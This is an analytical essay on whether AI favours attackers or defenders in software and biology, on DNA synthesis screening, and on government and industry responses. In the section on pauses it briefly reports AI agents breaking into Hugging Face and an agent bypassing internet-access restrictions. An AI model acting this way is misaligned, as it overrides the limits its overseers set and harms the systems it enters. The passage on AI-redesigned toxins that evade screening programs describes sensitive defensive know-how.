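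The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, but Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws. The PHP flaws give this some support, since two companies found them separately with the same AI model. Such overlap would favour defenders, and if both sides found exactly the same flaws, attackers would hold no zero-days.

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. AI now writes a great deal of new code, and defenders can eliminate flaws only if they find them faster than programmers and AI create new ones.

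More investment doesn't always help the defender. Suppose a defender fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting. In an attack with 100 missiles, one gets through on average. If both sides build ten times as many weapons, ten get through. Interceptors can't fill the sky, because they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might be able to provide something close to that coverage, since drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, but they call it far from certain. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work, so their result is no reason to expect that more spending will eventually protect people from such attacks.

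### Software can be repaired quickly, but is it?

Chan and colleagues expect AI to help attackers and defenders at similar speeds in largely digital fields, since it can find a flaw and write the fix. They are more worried about disease, because a virus spreads by itself while a vaccine has to be distributed.

Defenders often waste the advantage they have in software. Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Many organisations delay a fix because they have to test whether it will break something else, or because they run equipment that nobody updates any more.

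Murphy and Stone (2025) also point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that, under the theory, growing investment helps defenders in the long run only if companies actually invest. A company that does nothing doesn't get the benefit shown in the last row of the table.

AI may also leave less time to install a fix. Once a developer publishes one, attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs. GPT-6.2 Astra turned publicly known Chrome flaws into working attacks in more than half of its attempts. If building an attack takes hours instead of weeks, a hospital that updates its systems once a month is in more danger, even if AI wrote the fix on the first day.

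COVID-19 suggests that designing vaccines faster might help little against a disease. Moderna and its partners settled on the design of their vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020. American regulators authorised it eleven months later, in December, so even instant design would have saved less than a week. By contrast, an outbreak that starts with 100 people and doubles every four days would reach everyone on Earth in about 105 days if nothing slowed it.

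*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even defenders with a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

Some protections against disease work without anyone knowing what the disease is. Air filters and well-fitting masks remove particles from the air whether they carry influenza or something new. If each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters and masks prevent 70% of those infections, each person infects 0.9 others on average and the outbreak shrinks. This works only for diseases that spread through the air, and only where people wear the masks and buildings have the filters. But people can install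 filters and store masks years before an outbreak, when nobody has yet seen the virus that a vaccine would have to target.

### Developing protection first

In 2002 Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* describes the aim as shaping the direction of progress, not stopping it.

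*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) divides technologies that reduce risk into three groups. Safety technologies make a risky product less dangerous, as a filter on an AI model's answers might. Defensive technologies protect people from harm, as a vaccine does. Substitutes provide the same benefit more safely, as solar power does in place of coal. A government can fund all three and delay the riskiest work until they are ready.

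Faster research can reverse the order in which technologies arrive, even when it helps attackers and defenders equally. Suppose a dangerous technology needs ten years of research. Protection against it needs eight years of research and one year to build a factory, so it arrives a year before the danger. If AI makes all research ten times as fast but doesn't speed up construction, the danger arrives after 12 months and the protection after almost 22. If the government builds the factory in advance, protection arrives first again, in less than ten months.

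That is only possible if the government can build a useful factory before it knows exactly what the factory will make. Vaccine plants that can switch between products are one example. Air filters avoid the problem altogether.

The programmer Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related programme in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it "d/acc", where "d" stands mainly for "defensive" and "acc" for "acceleration". He wants protection against disease, cyberattacks, physical attack and false information to improve faster, preferably through tools that people can use without giving more power to a central authority. This approach addresses the worry that protecting people against an easily made weapon would require governments to watch everyone.

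But many tools help both defenders and attackers. A model that predicts which mutations let a virus escape immunity would help vaccine designers as well as anyone who wanted to make such a virus. The International AI Safety Report says that defensive AI work can speed up attacks in unpredictable ways. Chan and colleagues give a more hopeful example in their paper on measuring automation. If AI gets good at forecasting how and when people might attempt an attack before it gets good at helping them carry it out, defenders will be better prepared at every stage.

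*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* criticises defensive acceleration more broadly, arguing that technologies have no fixed balance between offence and defence because their effect depends on how states use them and respond to one another. Missile defence, for example, can make a rival fear that its deterrent will stop working. The essay concludes that peace comes from statecraft rather than invention, though it accepts that some defensive work in biology is very promising.

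This criticism applies to weapons that deter, but hardly to an air filter, since no country feels threatened by cleaner air in its neighbour's schools. It makes sense to spend first on protection that nobody can use to attack, and to look much harder at tools that help both attackers and defenders. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), asking whether the overall balance favours attack or defence is probably not very useful. Either way, the aim would still be to move it towards defence.

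### Checking orders for DNA

DNA synthesis screening is a good test of these ideas because it protects against misuse without stopping much useful work. Many laboratories order long pieces of DNA from companies, which make the molecules from a sequence the laboratory sends.

A company that screens orders compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, a specialist decides whether it matters, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The company also checks who the customer is and whether the order has a legitimate purpose. Most orders pass with little delay.

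Many large suppliers do this voluntarily. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, has estimated that its members hold about 80% of world capacity. But a customer refused by one company can try another, so the remaining suppliers matter more than their share of capacity suggests. Some laboratories also own small machines that make DNA on site, which need separate controls.

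Screening can also fail at companies that do use it. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and that 36 had sent them. Someone with the fragments would still have to assemble them into a virus, and assembling DNA was one of the hardest tasks for the beginners in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Even so, the result means screening was stopping far fewer orders than its supporters had hoped.

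AI creates another gap because it can redesign a toxin so that its sequence no longer resembles known ones. A study led by Microsoft researchers, published in *Science* in October 2025, tested this on computers without making any toxins. Several screening programs missed many of the redesigned sequences, so the researchers privately told the developers and helped them write improvements. The updated programs caught about 97% of the designs predicted most likely to work. This biological defence could be repaired much like software. The remaining 3% still matters if an attacker can submit many designs, though some designs predicted to work may not.

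The law has changed more slowly than the software. In April 2024 the White House published a framework that told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would require suppliers to screen, but at the start of 2026 no federal law required it.

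Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory in the European Union, but it has no force until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Governments were still working on these rules in 2026, so they may have changed since.

Compulsory screening would cost little compared with most safety measures. It can't stop a state with its own laboratories, but it would hinder the small groups that AI might otherwise help most. This is true whether AI starts to help them in 2027 or 2040.

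### What should governments do if the date is uncertain?

Forecasts for general AI run from 2027 to after 2050, but governments can decide whether to act now without settling on a year, by comparing what another year's delay would save with what it might cost. Suppose a stockpile of reusable masks costs $10 billion, and waiting a year saves $1 billion in interest, storage and replacements. If the stockpile would prevent $1 trillion of damage in a severe pandemic, waiting makes sense only if the chance of such a pandemic in that year is below 0.1%.

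Someone who expects AI-designed pathogens in 2045 could still think the chance of needing the masks before they would otherwise be ready is higher than that, because natural pandemics count too. This decision depends on that chance and hardly at all on the median forecast date.

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, estimated that most of the safety practices that AI companies need would take more than two years to prepare. These include protection strong enough to stop well-funded attackers from stealing a company's models. A company that wanted this protection ready by the end of 2027 had to start by the end of 2025. If a company starts today and thinks there is a 30% chance it will need the protection within two years, it is accepting a 30% chance that the protection will be late.

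Preparing too early also carries risks. A government might write rules for a kind of AI that companies soon abandon, or lose public trust by warning about dangers that don't appear. But waiting for certainty can lead to bad rules too. In their paper on measuring automation, Chan and colleagues warn that rapid progress could push officials into hasty restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. A government can reduce both problems by drafting a rule early and deciding what evidence would be needed before it takes effect.

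Some measures are worthwhile on any timeline because they take a long time and would be useful even if AI progress stopped.

| Measure | What takes time | Benefit if advanced AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner indoor air and stored masks | Manufacturing and installing equipment | Fewer ordinary respiratory infections |
| Compulsory DNA screening | Passing laws and getting other countries to join | An obstacle to attackers who use existing knowledge |
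| Faster software repairs | Replacing old systems and training staff | Fewer ordinary break-ins |
| Better security for AI models | Redesigning data centres and working practices | Less theft by criminals and foreign states |
| Regular reports on AI research | Agreeing on measures and collecting a few years of data | Better forecasts and better-informed regulation |

A long halt to AI development doesn't belong in this table because it becomes more expensive the longer it lasts, and its value depends heavily on how close the danger is and how people use the extra time.

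### What do Chan and colleagues propose?

Governments may find it harder to speed up decisions than to buy equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if everything had happened ten times as fast, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to reply to the Soviet leader. His brother Robert later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course. AI advisers could help leaders understand a crisis faster, but leaders would still have to read the advice, argue about it and persuade their allies.

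In their paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare before AI progress accelerates further. Their first priority is for companies to give governments and independent auditors standard figures, such as how much research AI does, how quickly algorithms improve and how companies split spending between people, experiments and AI workers. Companies would also report incidents involving AI systems they use only internally.

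Governments could go further and place inspectors inside AI companies, much as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants. Laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice either don't cover internal research well enough or don't specify which figures companies must report. The METR study, for example, changed several forecasts, but Anthropic chose whether to allow it and which parts outsiders could read. If companies had to report to a regulator, they could still keep trade secrets from their rivals, but not from the regulator.

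Their second priority is steering, which includes the ability to slow AI research. A government could require certain safeguards before a company expands automated research, or limit how quickly its models may become more capable. It could also agree with data-centre operators on how to pause a particular research project in an emergency. Some tests would run on computers with no outside connection. Governments could also encourage useful work, for example by promising to buy treatments for neglected diseases if somebody develops them.

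Such limits need a reliable measure of capability. METR's estimates of Anthropic's pace varied widely with the method, so a company close to a limit would have a strong incentive to argue for a different method. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to define when an intelligence explosion starts. They also warn that a government could misuse these powers by slowing every company except a favoured one.

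Their third priority is adaptation, which includes emergency plans for crises such as sudden job losses and AI that escapes human control. They also propose using AI safely in government to help officials respond faster, funding medical protection against AI-assisted biological attacks, and giving citizens AI tools to detect and challenge the state's unlawful uses of AI. Most of this would be useful even if AI advances slowly. The powers to limit research are harder to justify without evidence of danger, which is a good reason to start with visibility.

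### Pauses, an accord and talks

Some AI companies had paused part of their work before anyone required it. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

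On 12 September, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for the whole industry to slow down. It proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, having the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and then seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first of these. According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026), Altman promised that OpenAI would also accept such evaluators. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

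OpenAI paused again later in September, this time after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that the company would stop most training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

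On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, so at least part of the pause lasted less than two months. These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a while without collapsing. But each followed a specific incident and ended when the company decided it was safe to continue, so they are weak evidence that companies would accept a long slowdown that outsiders control.

The American government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. If the auditors see internal research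 and can publish what they find, they could provide some of the visibility that Chan and colleagues want. The accord doesn't commit anyone to slow down, and Trump said the same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

The United States and China have also started to talk. After Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

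The two governments announced a way to communicate, without any limit on what either may build. That could still prevent a disaster if, for example, one country's AI agents accidentally attacked the other's computers and the first country's government quickly explained what had happened. An agreement to slow down would be much harder to check. Rendall and colleagues note that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is difficult to count, and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong. Chan and colleagues recommend developing ways to verify an agreement before governments need one.

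### Would slowing down do more harm than good?

Each year of delay could lead to deaths that AI would have prevented by producing cures sooner. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose earlier AI progress would have prevented 5% of one year's deaths, so that a one-year pause leads to three million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the pause would save as many lives as were lost if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by about 0.04 percentage points.

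By that calculation, even a small reduction in risk would justify a pause, and three million is probably too high for a single year, since human trials would still take years. But nobody can show that a pause would reduce the risk by 0.04 points. It might have no effect, or increase the risk by giving a less careful developer the lead. A pause could also delay protective tools, such as AI that helps defenders find software flaws. Some researchers also think they need more capable models to learn how to make such models safe.

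Another objection is that rivals wouldn't stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe this argument as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. They argue that this leaves out the dangers that racing creates for the racer, including war and loss of control over AI. The first two rows of the table use their illustrative scores for one country, and the last row subtracts 1.5 points for those dangers.

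| The country's choice | Score if its rival holds back | Score if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, ignoring the added danger | 4 | 2 |
| Race, counting the added danger | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Once a country takes the danger of racing into account, it does better to hold back if its rival also holds back, but it still does better to race if its rival races. Its decision then depends on trust, which depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think governments can influence that decision through cooperation and deterrence. Rendall and colleagues add that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American race could lead China to start racing too.

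Competition has already weakened one company's safety promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards in February 2026, and would now pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei's call for coordination seven months later is consistent with that change, since a company unwilling to pause alone may still want all companies to pause together.

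Others think society should become more resilient and stop trying to restrain AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands are hard to enforce and concentrate power. They prefer defences that work no matter who has the technology. Their argument is persuasive for cyberattacks, because useful models spread and defenders need them too. It is less persuasive for a pathogen or a mirror bacterium, because there may be no adequate defence when it first appears, and it may then be too late to build one.

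Resilience and restraint can also support each other. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. Even a well-timed pause would only delay the danger unless people used it to fix software, install filters and close the gaps in DNA screening.
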